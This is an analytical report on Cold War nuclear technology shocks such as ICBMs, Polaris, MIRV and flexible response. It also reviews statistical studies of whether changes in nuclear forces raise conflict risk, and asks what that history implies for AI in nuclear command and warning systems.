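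Surviving an attack is also only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter set for a retaliatory force. The force has to be safe and affordable to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation. The chances of clearing each hurdle multiply, so if each weapon had an 80% chance at each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third would destroy their targets. The enemy would also choose the attack that exploited the force's weakest point. Wohlstetter complained that Western writers assumed "Western-preferred-Soviet strategies", such as a mass bomber raid over the Arctic that would give plenty of warning.

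Many people believed that a third of SAC's bombers were always in the air and so safe from attack. Wohlstetter calculated from congressional testimony that the average bomber flew 31 hours a month, about 4% of the time, including flights without bombs. He also didn't think the new missiles would solve the problem by themselves, since shortly before, people had supposed that ballistic missiles on the ground were invulnerable.

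Wohlstetter called the matters he was discussing "wildly uncertain" and pointed out that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to about $2 million in 1957. Patrick Blackett, a Nobel laureate in physics who had done military research during the war, had doubted as late as 1956 that a hydrogen bomb would fit on an ICBM. He was wrong, and his reassuring calculations about bomber bases were wrong as a result.

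The paper forecast that deterrence in the 1960s would be "neither inevitable nor impossible", and that the United States might lack it at critical moments unless it made hard choices about basing and defence. The forecast is hard to test because the United States did make many of those choices. The absence of a Soviet attack fits equally well with Wohlstetter's view that protective measures were necessary and his opponents' view that they weren't.

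Readers also used the paper selectively. In February 1959 Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* used Wohlstetter's argument to call for "overwhelming" strength. But Wohlstetter had said that trying to match or exceed the Soviet striking force confused the issue, and that the ability to strike second was what counted.

### The missile gap

Wohlstetter's worry was urgent only if the Soviets were about to have hundreds of ICBMs. The fear that they would soon be far ahead of the United States became known as the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election. The successive official estimates went like this:

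| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | could reach 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| December 1958 | could reach 500, probably in 1962, possibly in 1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 in mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | for mid-1961: about 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 at that time (the Air Force said about 50) |

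The true figure in 1961 was about four. In *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963), printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the agencies concluded that the Soviets had put their first type of ICBM on only four launchers at one site. A CIA forecast for 1961, made a year ahead, was therefore too high by a factor of nearly 40.

The first two rows are estimates of what the Soviets could do, not predictions of what they would do. The CIA's *Recent National Intelligence Estimates on Soviet ICBM Capabilities* (1959) says that analysts had no evidence of Soviet intentions, so they arbitrarily picked 100 and 500 missiles as yardsticks for how fast the Soviets could build. Greg Thielmann, in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, says that the Pentagon first distinguished between possible and probable Soviet forces in January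 1960. Before then, the public debate compared possible Soviet missiles with planned American ones.

Analysts also began to stand by their forecast when the evidence for it was missing. In May 1958 they pushed back their date for the first Soviet missiles by six months because there had been fewer test flights than predicted. That November there was still a shortage of tests, but they kept the date. According to the CIA memorandum, this was partly because they increasingly suspected that Soviet engineers had a different approach to testing.

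The same thing happened with launch sites. In April 1960, a working group of the intelligence agencies reported that the only operational Soviet ICBM site was the test range. That August, in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the agencies agreed that they could not positively identify any other. They said the direct evidence was insufficient, relied partly on what they took to be Soviet strategic ideas, and produced three forecasts for mid-1963, of 200, 400 and 700 launchers. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that setting it aside led to "unrealistic over-estimation". He was right, though his own figure was also too high.

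*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, Bird and Bird's CIA history of the episode, attributes the gap to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence collection, biased analysis, Soviet deception and the real success of the Soviet tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He told his son that the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as Americans believed in Soviet power. The Air Force, whose estimates were consistently the highest, had an interest in the threat appearing large, though Thielmann finds it hard to be sure of its motives.

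Photographs from reconnaissance aircraft and then satellites ended the dispute. They let the agencies firmly identify launch sites in the field for the first time, and by September 1961 the agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the count in October 1963 was 105 to 120.

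Their next long-range forecast was much less accurate. In 1963 they expected 400 to 700 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1969. By October 1972 the Soviets had about 1,527, far more than forecast even allowing for the extra three years. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says analysts in the 1960s failed to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile numbers. In the 1950s analysts had made the opposite mistake of overestimating Soviet determination. The agencies could use satellites to count missiles, but not to learn what Soviet leaders would decide five years later.

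After the ICBM appeared in 1957, estimates of its numbers were wrong by more than a factor of ten, and experts disagreed about whether it made deterrence easy or precarious. The largest errors concerned the other side's intentions. But some of this uncertainty lasted only four years, because launch sites are large, fixed and visible in photographs.

### Alerts, silos and submarines

The United States acted before it had the photographs. According to Bird and Bird, it started or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once after the Soviet tests and Sputnik. By 1960 SAC kept about a third of its bombers fuelled and armed on the ground, ready to take off within 15 minutes. It also kept a few nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock for most of the 1960s. Wohlstetter had warned that this would increase the risk of accidents. SAC stopped these flights in 1968, after a bomber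 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near its base at Thule in Greenland.

Alerts protected bombers only if the warning came in time, and warning systems produced false alarms. Silos and submarines offered better protection because their missiles could survive an attack without a hasty launch. The United States sent its first submarine with Polaris missiles on patrol in November 1960 and began putting solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles in underground silos in 1962.

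American analysts predicted this effect in February 1960. *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* estimated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 to be very sure of severely damaging SAC's air bases and unprotected missile sites. Even then, they would face retaliation from bombers in the air, missiles in protected sites, aircraft carriers and submarines. After 1961, each new American silo would raise the number of missiles the Soviets would need, so the dangerous period would have been short even if the missile gap had been real.

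The Soviets protected their own missiles much more slowly. The 1963 estimate put 80 to 85% of their ICBMs in unprotected sites with slow, cumbersome launch procedures, and forecast that a third would be in silos by mid-1965. The agencies concluded that Soviet leaders were willing to tolerate limited intercontinental forces and "considerable vulnerability over a long period of time". This fits poorly with Wohlstetter's picture of rivals who exploit or fix every weakness as soon as they can. The Soviets had put their money into medium-range missiles instead, with 250 to 300 launchers by 1961, mostly within range of Europe.

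The ICBM also affected crises differently than people had feared. Khrushchev began to threaten the Western position in Berlin in November 1958, when Americans believed he was ahead in missiles, and the September 1961 estimate exposed his bluff at the height of that crisis. A common explanation for why he sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 is that he had few ICBMs but plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from there. If that is right, a shortage of Soviet ICBMs helped cause the worst crisis of the missile age.

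The missile's speed and range forced both sides to react, but how they reacted depended on an awkward first-generation Soviet missile, a new kind of satellite and a very large American budget. An analyst in 1957 could not have predicted these three factors, even with complete knowledge of the rocket.

### Missiles at sea

Most accounts treat the submarine-launched missile as the change that stabilised deterrence, because the submarines are so hard to find. People at the time expected this, sometimes too confidently. Wohlstetter thought Polaris would be an extremely important part of the deterrent but objected to presenting it as a guaranteed solution.

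The two sides gained this benefit at different times. The Soviet Union had about 50 ballistic missile submarines in 1963, according to an estimate from that year, but each carried only two or three missiles with a range of 350 nautical miles and had to surface to fire them. Some of the nuclear-powered boats were unreliable, and the crews weren't making training voyages to likely combat areas. The Soviets had given these submarines a second-strike role, probably in part because they weren't good enough for anything else. By October 1972 the Soviets had 516 submarine missile launchers, and the newer missiles had a much longer range.

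The effect of submarine missiles also changed as they became more accurate. Early ones were too inaccurate to threaten silos, so they were useful mainly for retaliating against cities. The American Trident D-5, which entered service in 1990, was accurate enough to threaten silos. Submarine missiles, which had discouraged a first strike, could now be used in one, although the submarines were as well hidden as before.

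Submarines were also never completely safe. Austin Long and Brendan Green argue that American intelligence tracked Soviet submarines and mobile missiles more successfully than most scholars assumed. If so, the submarine's reputation for making deterrence stable comes partly from what people believed at the time, and today's tracking may be less new than it seems.

### Missile defence and MIRV

Missile defence caused alarm because even an imperfect system might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. In the 1960s the Soviets spent heavily on an interceptor system known in the West as Galosh. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, says that few American experts thought it would work, and that the Soviets found it bizarre to think a defence could be dangerous.

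MIRV, which was partly an answer to such defences, also made a first strike against missile silos easier. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 200 missiles to destroy all 100 silos, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, it would need only 20 and could keep 80 in reserve. The defender could do the same to the attacker, so it has a reason to fire before its missiles are lost.

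The 1972 agreements limited missile defence far more than they limited MIRVs. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side only two small defended areas, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The accompanying Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement froze the number of launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. A later treaty that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles never took effect.

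So the competition moved from numbers to quality. According to Gavin, after 1972 the United States funded the MX missile, Trident D-5, Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber, all of which emphasised features such as accuracy, stealth and speed that arguably worked against stability. By the late 1970s many Americans feared that Soviet MIRVs could destroy the Minuteman force in its silos. In 1983 a presidential commission under the retired general Brent Scowcroft played down the danger, because no Soviet attack could destroy the silos, bombers and submarines together. The predictions about MIRVs were therefore right about silos but wrong about deterrence as a whole, mainly because the submarines could survive an attack.

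Supporters of the treaties credit them with slowing the arms race and starting a period of better relations. Gavin thinks they helped to end that period, because they energised hardliners in Washington and led Soviet generals to press for the SS-20, a mobile missile aimed at Western Europe. American negotiators had called mobility and reduced vulnerability good for stability. The SS-20 met both of these technical criteria, but it still set off the Euromissile crisis of the late 1970s and early 1980s.

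### Battlefield weapons and flexible response

The United States began deploying battlefield nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1950s to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies. In 1954 NATO adopted a strategy, MC 48, which assumed that it would use nuclear weapons almost from the start of a major war. Supporters expected this to deter invasion cheaply, while critics expected any use of the weapons to escalate to general nuclear war.

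The economist Thomas Schelling made the critics' point to Kennedy in a memorandum during the Berlin crisis of 1961. He thought a regional nuclear campaign would "come to a pause, or it would blow up into general war". Schelling still wanted nuclear weapons to be usable, and he proposed small strikes to frighten Soviet leaders and show resolve, with the destruction of the target as a side effect. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the memorandum had made a "deep impression" on the president.

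Flexible response, which the Kennedy administration developed and NATO adopted in 1967, drew on ideas of this kind. Its supporters expected smaller options to make NATO's threats more believable. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, explained long afterwards what he thought was wrong with Schelling's version. If the United States used three weapons, the Soviets might use six, and the United States would then use twelve, until one side decided to gain the advantage of a full first strike. Even in the last decades of the Cold War, according to *The Return of Nuclear Escalation* (2023), NATO planned to respond to losing a conventional war by using a few nuclear weapons, probably tactical ones, to coerce the other side.

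No one tried either strategy, so nobody knows whether Schelling or Nitze was right. The closest thing to a test was the Johnson administration's conventional bombing of North Vietnam. It followed Schelling's principle that gradual pain would change an enemy's behaviour, escalating in measured steps, and it failed. In Gavin's account, the Berlin crisis ended through a political bargain that had little to do with flexible response. The United States would keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviets would drop their demands on West Berlin.

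For both shocks, the only observable outcome is that the weapons were not used, which does not resolve Gavin's doubt about whether there was a war to deter.

### Does technology drive escalation?

The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge makes the most direct attempt to draw a lesson about new technology from this history. In *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks* (2019), she asks whether new weapons cause wars to escalate that otherwise would not. She considers both vertical escalation, in which a war becomes more intense, for example by going nuclear, and horizontal escalation, in which it spreads to new places. Leaders can escalate in either way deliberately or inadvertently.

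Technology could contribute to each type of escalation in a different way. It could make intentional escalation possible by giving leaders an option they lacked. Or it could make them believe that whoever moves first will win, and push them towards a step that neither side planned. Talmadge asks whether technology is an independent cause of escalation or what she calls an intervening variable, which only helps carry out what political leaders had already decided to do.

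Talmadge examines three Cold War cases, including MC 48. NATO threatened early nuclear use while its means to carry out the threat were still rudimentary, and its leaders were becoming more cautious by the time they could have carried it out. If technology had driven the threats, they should have grown as the weapons improved. Instead, Talmadge writes, "technologies and intentional escalatory threats moved in opposite directions". NATO had a political need for the threat because it had too few troops, and the search for weapons followed.

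Talmadge concludes from the cases that technology is "a sometimes necessary, but rarely sufficient, condition for escalation". Some escalation could not happen without the technology, but the technology alone seldom causes it. In *Assessing the Role of Emerging Technologies in Wartime Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a seminar on a wider set of historical cases, she reported a preliminary finding that when new technology did contribute to escalation, policymakers had usually engineered the link deliberately, and it had seldom come from mistakes or accidents.

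If this holds for AI, analysts who look only at whether a state has put AI into its nuclear systems can tell little about the danger until they also know what the state wants. A state that wants to frighten a rival will look for tools to do it, with or without AI.

But the Cold War is a poor test of a theory of escalation during war, because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. MC 48 shows what NATO planned and threatened, but not what would have happened days into a war, with bombers on alert and communications failing. This limitation matters most for the finding about accidents, since accidents would be most dangerous in such a war.

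Three cases are also weak evidence that new technology is rarely the main driver of escalation. If it were the main driver in one conflict out of four, three cases picked at random would still include no example 42% of the time, and Talmadge chose her cases deliberately.

Unlike the Cold War superpowers, India and Pakistan have fought each other as nuclear powers. *The People Behind the Guns*, a South Asian Voices review of Talmadge's article, applies her argument to two of their clashes. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil area of Kashmir soon after both countries had tested nuclear weapons, but it was following an old plan with old political aims. In 2019 India bombed a target inside Pakistan without the advanced Rafale fighter, which its prime minister later said he wished it had had. Neither decision to escalate depended on the newest equipment, which supports her argument.

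According to the review, Cold War lessons still may not transfer completely. The two countries share a contested border, one is much stronger, and each might believe that the other could gain a decisive advantage by striking first. A small technical improvement could therefore matter more there than it did between the superpowers. Talmadge's result is decent evidence that politics usually comes first when leaders escalate on purpose, but weak evidence about inadvertent escalation, which accounts for most of the worry about AI in warning and command systems.

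### History behind the theory

The theory used to judge whether these weapons were stabilising or destabilising rested partly on a reading of history. Gavin says that Schelling and his colleagues feared surprise attack, accidental war, inadvertent escalation and arms races because they believed, wrongly in his view, that these had caused the two world wars.

Nuclear strategists took Pearl Harbor as their model of a surprise attack. But the Roosevelt administration had demanded that Japan give up its alliance with Germany and Italy, and its gains in China and South-east Asia. Both governments knew this made war very likely, so only the place and timing of the attack surprised the Americans. The strategists' model of accidental war was 1914, when rigid mobilisation timetables supposedly dragged Europe into a war nobody wanted. Most historians now attribute that war to deliberate political choices.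 Arms races are also a doubtful cause of war. Britain and France had the most intense naval race of the mid-nineteenth century and did not go to war with each other.

If Gavin is right, the strategists used simplified stories about 1914 and 1941 to predict the effects of a new technology, and people could now make the same mistake by using a simplified story about the ICBM to predict the effects of AI. Gavin suggests that the technologies states have may matter less than what they want to do with them.

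His critique does not refute Wohlstetter, however. Bombers can be destroyed on the ground even if the war has been building for months. The American fleet at Pearl Harbor was vulnerable even though its government expected war, which is close to the situation Wohlstetter described. The history of 1914 is also only weak evidence that nuclear war could not start by accident, because armies then took days to mobilise and leaders had time to reconsider. Missiles that arrive in half an hour could make accidental war possible even if it had never happened before.

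Gavin's stronger point is that politics shaped relations between Washington and Moscow far more than weapons did. The two reached their understanding over Germany in 1963, when the United States had an overwhelming nuclear advantage and the balance was unstable by the standards of theory. Their relations broke down in the late 1970s, after the treaties that were supposed to secure stability. He doesn't claim that stability caused the breakdown. His point makes the effect of a technology shock hard to measure, because a political change at the same time could hide or imitate it.

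Historians also dispute whether the Cold War balance was ever as secure as the theory of the nuclear revolution said. The theory holds that once both sides have a second-strike capability, neither can win a war. It also holds that further weapons then add nothing, that crises become rare because challenging the status quo is pointless, and that this condition is almost impossible to undo. *Just Like Yesterday?*, a review of four books that attack the theory, notes that the superpowers did not behave as if they believed it and went on competing for advantage for decades.

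Brendan Green argues in *The Revolution That Failed* that the survivability of weapons "varied over time, by type, and across the superpowers". Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make a similar argument in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*. They argue that the small Soviet arsenal of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime but would have been a prime target once a war began. They also think that better sensors, accuracy and AI are now eroding the nuclear stalemate. None of these critics says that a disarming strike would have been easy or attractive. All four books concede that major war between nuclear powers is less likely than it was before the bomb.

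The review defends part of the old theory using the critics' own evidence. Leaders who fear that a small war could run out of control have a reason to avoid one, even if their arsenals aren't perfectly secure. That seems right. Soviet leaders lived with vulnerable missiles for years without a war, so perfect security was evidently not required to avoid one. The fear of losing control, which people usually list among the dangers of new technology, may therefore also have helped keep the peace.

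### Predictions and outcomes

The table's last column gives the factor that seems to have mattered most. This judgement is especially uncertain for the last two rows, because the war those weapons and plans were meant for never happened.

| Shock | What contemporaries predicted | What happened | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM | Hundreds of Soviet missiles by about 1961, and bombers at risk on the ground | About four launchers in 1961, a large build-up later, and crises over Berlin and Cuba | Soviet choices, satellite photographs, American silos and submarines |
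| Submarine missiles | A secure second strike | Largely true for the United States, much later for the Soviet Union | Range, reliability and how hard the submarines were to find |
| Missile defence | A temptation to strike first | A treaty confined it to small areas for 30 years | Doubts about whether it worked, and political agreement |
| MIRV | Silos become vulnerable, and crises more dangerous | Silos did become vulnerable, and no side attacked | Submarines and bombers that could still retaliate |
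| Battlefield weapons | Cheap deterrence, or uncontrollable escalation | Never used, as leaders grew more cautious | Probably politics in Europe |
| Flexible response | More believable threats, or a ladder to general war | Never tried with nuclear weapons | A political settlement over Germany, more than the strategy |

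## Statistical studies of nuclear forces and conflict

The six case histories can suggest why a new weapon had the effect it did, but they are too few to show how often new nuclear forces lead to conflict. To estimate that, political scientists count smaller conflicts across many pairs of states and many years. The ideal study for judging AI would date the arrival of each delivery system or posture, estimate how conflict changed afterwards, and work out how much of the estimate applies to AI. No published study appears to do all of this. The closest one estimates how delivery systems affect disputes between nuclear powers, but it doesn't discuss AI.

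### Counting disputes

In most of these studies each observation is one pair of states in one year, such as the United States and China in 1970. The researcher records what nuclear forces each state had and whether the pair had a militarized interstate dispute, which is a threat, display or use of force, including war. A regression estimates how the chance of a dispute varies with those forces, after allowing for other influences such as distance, trade and the balance of conventional power. It usually also allows for the number of years since the pair's last dispute, because pairs that had a dispute recently are more likely to have another.

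Researchers study disputes because there are enough of them to analyze statistically. But most disputes do not come close to nuclear war, and according to an old theory, the risk of disputes and the risk of nuclear war can move in opposite directions.

### The stability-instability paradox

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that a stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts more likely, an idea known as the stability-instability paradox. If both sides have a secure second-strike capability, neither has much reason to use nuclear weapons, so each can start a limited war without much fear of escalation. During the Cold War, this reasoning led some American strategists to worry that the Soviet Union would feel free to invade Western Europe. Robert Jervis doubted that it would, because an attacker could never be sure of keeping a conventional war under control.

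*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, an unpublished draft by Kroenig and Trager (2015), models the paradox formally. Either of two states can start a conventional war, and both then decide simultaneously whether to launch a nuclear first strike. In an example with invented numbers, the states are arguing over something worth 1 unit. State 1 holds 30% of it but would win a conventional war 60% of the time, so it wants to fight only if the war would cost it less than 0.3. Each side's cost of war is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and both sides know the costs. A nuclear war costs the side that starts it 3 units times its chance of failure.

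If a first strike would succeed 60% of the time, its expected value is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6, which is worse than any conventional war. Neither side has a reason to go nuclear, and a conventional war breaks out 30% of the time. If a first strike would succeed 80% of the time, its expected value is 0.2 for either side. A conventional war can then stay conventional only if both sides expect to get more than 0.2 from it, and the probability of one falls to 6%. At 90%, conventional war never happens. Both sides know that it would turn nuclear at once, so State 1 accepts what it has.

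The conclusion depends on how the model is set up, as Kroenig and Trager acknowledge. In some other models, a nuclear advantage makes the stronger side more aggressive, so an unstable balance produces more conventional conflict. In Robert Powell's 2015 model, a weak but determined state can gain from nuclear risk, because the risk stops a stronger rival from using its full conventional strength. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* similarly models conventional forces as affecting both the battlefield balance and the risk that a war goes nuclear. Because reasonable models predict effects in opposite directions, data are needed to test the paradox.

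### Comparing nuclear pairs with everyone else

Robert Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) is the best-known early statistical test of the stability-instability paradox. It compares pairs of states in which both had nuclear weapons with nearly all other pairs in the world. Nuclear pairs were much less likely to fight wars but more likely to have low-level disputes, as the paradox predicts.

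In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller pointed out that the earlier work implied that nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. That figure is not credible. Regressions tend to produce such extreme ratios when one group has almost no wars, because the best-fitting estimate of that group's risk is then close to zero. After changing the method and controlling for earlier conflict between the same states, Bell and Miller found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and others, either in wars or in low-level disputes.

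A deeper problem is that pairs of states without nuclear weapons are a poor comparison group for nuclear pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, scored conflict from 0 to 6 for each pair of states from 1954 to 2010. Pairs without nuclear weapons averaged 0.01 and nuclear pairs averaged 0.25. This twenty-five-fold difference can't be read as the effect of nuclear weapons, because most of the more than 513,000 non-nuclear observations are of pairs like Tanzania and Turkey, which have little to fight about. Those pairs are weak evidence of what India and Pakistan would have done without nuclear weapons.

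The nuclear group is just as uneven. It has 44 pairs and 1,115 observations, and 25 of the pairs had no conflict. Based on the averages that Bailo and Goldsmith report, five pairs account for roughly 85% of the conflict between nuclear states. India and Pakistan account for about a quarter of the conflict but only 2% of the observations. An average over the whole group therefore mostly reflects a few rivalries, each with its own history.

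### A 950% increase

Kroenig and Trager studied only nuclear states. They recorded when each one first had missiles or bombers that could reach each of the others, or missiles on submarines. They called a pair stable in a given year if both states could hit each other's homeland, and unstable otherwise. From 1950 to 1992, stable pairs had disputes in 32 of 306 yearly observations (10%), and unstable pairs in 14 of 318 (4%).

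In the raw counts, disputes were about 2.4 times as common among stable pairs as among unstable ones. The regression estimates a much larger difference, with a yearly chance of a dispute of 0.05% for an unstable pair and 0.5% for a stable one, a rise of about 950%.

Both of these probabilities are far below the 7% of years in which nuclear pairs actually had disputes. They describe an imaginary pair that is average in trade, distance and everything else, whereas real disputes were concentrated in hostile pairs that were far from average. The choice of pair matters because this kind of regression, called a probit, gives each pair a score, and the chance of a dispute is the area under a bell curve below that score. A 4% chance corresponds to a score of −1.75. Stability adds 1.05, which raises the score to −0.70 and the chance to 24%, a sixfold rise. The same addition would take a pair that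 starts at 30% to about 70%, only slightly more than double.

The percentage is also imprecise. The 95% range for the risk is almost zero to 0.4% for the unstable pair and almost zero to 3.4% for the stable pair. The estimated effect is more than three times its standard error, so its direction is better established than its size. But for a pair that starts at a 4% risk, the 95% range for the effect gives a new risk of anywhere from 9% to 47%.

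The draft includes several checks, and the table makes them comparable by applying each estimate to a pair with a 4% yearly risk.

| Version of the test | Effect of stability on the score | A 4% risk becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 1.053 | 24% |
| Allowing for how likely each pair was to become stable | 1.043 | 24% |
| Also calling a pair unstable if one side has at least 75% of the warheads | 0.544 | 11% |
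| Leaving out the US–Soviet and India–Pakistan pairs | 0.317 | 8% |

Leaving out the two main rivalries shrinks the effect by 70%, though it stays positive and statistically significant. Kroenig and Trager say the omission did not affect their key findings. India and Pakistan contribute only three years to the data, so nearly all of the drop comes from leaving out the United States and the Soviet Union. In the second row, the effect on the score hardly changes, yet the draft reports a rise in probability of roughly 400% instead of 950%. The headline percentage shouldn't be applied to any new case, including AI.

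### What the measure leaves out

The main measure counts the United States and the Soviet Union as stable from 1956, a year before the first Soviet ICBM test and two years before Wohlstetter warned that bombers were vulnerable. The arrival of ICBMs, submarine missiles and MIRVs therefore doesn't change how the most important pair is coded. The study tests what happens when a state first becomes able to hit its rival, which is a bigger and simpler change than most of the six shocks.

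The warhead measure picks up some later changes, but it classifies some crises differently from the main measure. The United States had well over three quarters of the two countries' warheads in the early 1960s, so those years are unstable by the warhead measure but stable by the main one. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis, two of the most dangerous moments in the record, therefore count for or against nuclear stability depending on which measure is used.

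Nine nuclear states can also form at most 36 pairs, so the 624 observations amount to about 17 years per pair. If years from the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, then by the formula used earlier for overlapping shocks, 17 years carry about as much information as four independent ones. That would raise the p-value for the raw difference (the chance of seeing a gap this large if stability had no effect) from 0.004 to about 0.16. The regressions adjust for repeated observations of the same pair, but the usual adjustment tends to understate the uncertainty with so few pairs.

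### States choose when to deploy

Governments often deploy new missiles because they expect a dispute. Suppose a state faces a 30% yearly chance of a dispute in tense periods and 5% in calm ones, and deploys new missiles in every tense period but no calm one. Disputes would be six times as common in years with the new missiles as in years without them, even if the missiles had no effect.

Kroenig and Trager tried to address reverse causation. They looked for something that would affect a state's nuclear forces without affecting conflict in any other way, which would have allowed a cleaner estimate, but found nothing suitable. Instead, they used the two states' overall power to predict how likely each pair was to become stable, and added that prediction to the regression. It had no significant effect, which they took as evidence against reverse causation. This evidence is weak because national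 power captures whether a state could afford better forces but not whether it felt threatened, and because the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

Leaving out the main rivals is a better check, because those pairs are the most likely to have built forces with each other in mind. It also shrank the effect more than any other check.

Changes in forces and politics also tend to come in clusters. Between 1957 and 1962 the superpowers gained ICBMs, submarine missiles, silos and reconnaissance satellites, while the Kennedy administration was rethinking American strategy. A yearly count of disputes between two countries can't separate the effects of five changes in six years. China became able to reach the United States with a missile in 1981, according to the draft's data, but the two governments had established diplomatic relations in 1979. It would be hard to know how much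 the missile contributed to any change in how often they had disputes in the 1980s.

### One pair out of three

Bailo and Goldsmith used synthetic control, a method for situations with no good comparison case. The researcher builds an artificial comparison from a weighted mix of real cases that didn't go through the change, choosing the weights so that the mix tracks the real case as closely as possible before the change. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect.

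For India and Pakistan, counted as a nuclear pair from 1990, the best artificial pair was a mix of 56.5% Egypt and Israel, 32.4% Greece and Turkey, and 10.6% Nicaragua and Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile and Argentina. None of these pairs is much like India and Pakistan, but the mix's conflict score followed theirs reasonably well up to 1990. After that, the real pair's score jumped while the artificial pair's hardly changed, as the paradox predicts.

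They repeated the exercise for two other rivalries. China and India became a nuclear pair in 1988 by their dating, and conflict between them afterwards stayed close to the artificial pair's, near zero. North Korea and the United States became a nuclear pair in 2006, and conflict then fell below the artificial pair's level. The paradox therefore fits one case out of three. Powell's refinement, which predicts more conflict only when the weaker state cares more about the issue, doesn't fit much better. Powell put both Pakistan and North Korea in that category, but conflict rose as predicted only in Pakistan's case.

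The three results aren't equally solid. The North Korean one rests on only four years of data (2007–2010), and the artificial pair tracked the real one less well beforehand. In the Indian and Pakistani result, any war with at least 1,000 deaths gets the same top score for deaths, and the score is a five-year average, so the Kargil fighting of 1999 produces a higher peak than the much larger war of 1971. Frequent small clashes account for part of the jump after 1990. The method also can't separate the effect of nuclear weapons from that of other changes around 1990, such as the growing insurgency in Kashmir.

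Studies of nuclear rivals have used respectable methods and reached opposite conclusions. Kroenig and Trager find that a stable nuclear balance makes disputes much more likely, while Bailo and Goldsmith find little systematic support for the stability-instability paradox. The studies don't measure quite the same thing, since the first compares kinds of nuclear balance and the second compares having nuclear weapons with not having them. But their disagreement is a reason for caution in using either result to forecast the effects of AI, which no dataset yet covers.

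### Changes in posture

Vipin Narang's research on regional nuclear powers is the statistical work that comes closest to testing a change in strategy. He divides these states into those that hope a nuclear crisis will bring a powerful patron to their aid, those that promise to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and those that threaten to use nuclear weapons first against a conventional invasion. His main finding is that simply having the bomb does little to deter conventional attack, and that the threat of first use deters it best.

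Pakistan gives the clearest before-and-after comparison because it moved from relying on a patron to threatening first use around 1998. But it also tested nuclear weapons openly that year, and the Kargil war followed a year later. Specialists disagree about why India showed restraint in that war. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief of the time, who said that leaders held back mainly to win international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks that public anger and an approaching election would have outweighed world opinion, so Pakistan's nuclear weapons must have been the reason. Bailo and Goldsmith quote both and doubt that the evidence can decide between them. Given this disagreement, coding the war as a success for Pakistan's posture would make the data look more precise than they are.

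Narang's result matters for AI mainly because some uses of AI would change a state's nuclear posture. A state that gave software authority to launch, or let officers fire on a machine's warning, would be making a riskier threat, and Narang's findings suggest that this might deter more conventional attacks. That would look like a success in statistics on conventional attacks, which would not show any increase in the risk of launching by mistake.

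### Nuclear superiority and crises

Other studies examine crises instead of yearly disputes. In a 2013 study of 52 pairs of states in nuclear crises, Kroenig reported that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats meant to force a change in another state's behaviour, and found that threats by nuclear states succeeded no more often than threats by other states.

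American advocates of a larger arsenal still rely on the claim that nuclear superiority makes China and Russia back down. Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, finds both the logic and the evidence for this claim seriously flawed, because nuclear crises are "intensely personal, uncertain, and contextual". Superiority could still have an effect on average, even if individual crises are hard to predict. A better objection is that states choose which crises to enter. A state that expects to lose because of its inferior arsenal will avoid the crisis, so the crises on record are the ones that weaker states thought they had some chance of winning.

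The same objection applies to any count of crises in which one side has better AI. If a state trusted its software to find enemy submarines, its rivals might avoid confronting it, and there would be no crisis to count.

### Spending and indirect conflict

*Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) studies military spending in general, not just nuclear forces, in 161 countries over 75 years. It estimates how spending in each year relates to conflict in later years, allowing for fixed differences between countries, worldwide trends and recent conflict. A 12% rise in a country's spending, about the average yearly change, has no significant link with conflict in the next few years. Ten years later, it is associated with a 2% lower chance of conflict, relative to the average.

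The same 12% rise is associated with a 3.6% lower long-run risk for democracies but a 0.84% higher risk for autocracies. The average effect also comes mostly from civil wars, so it is a poor guide to deterrence between nuclear powers.

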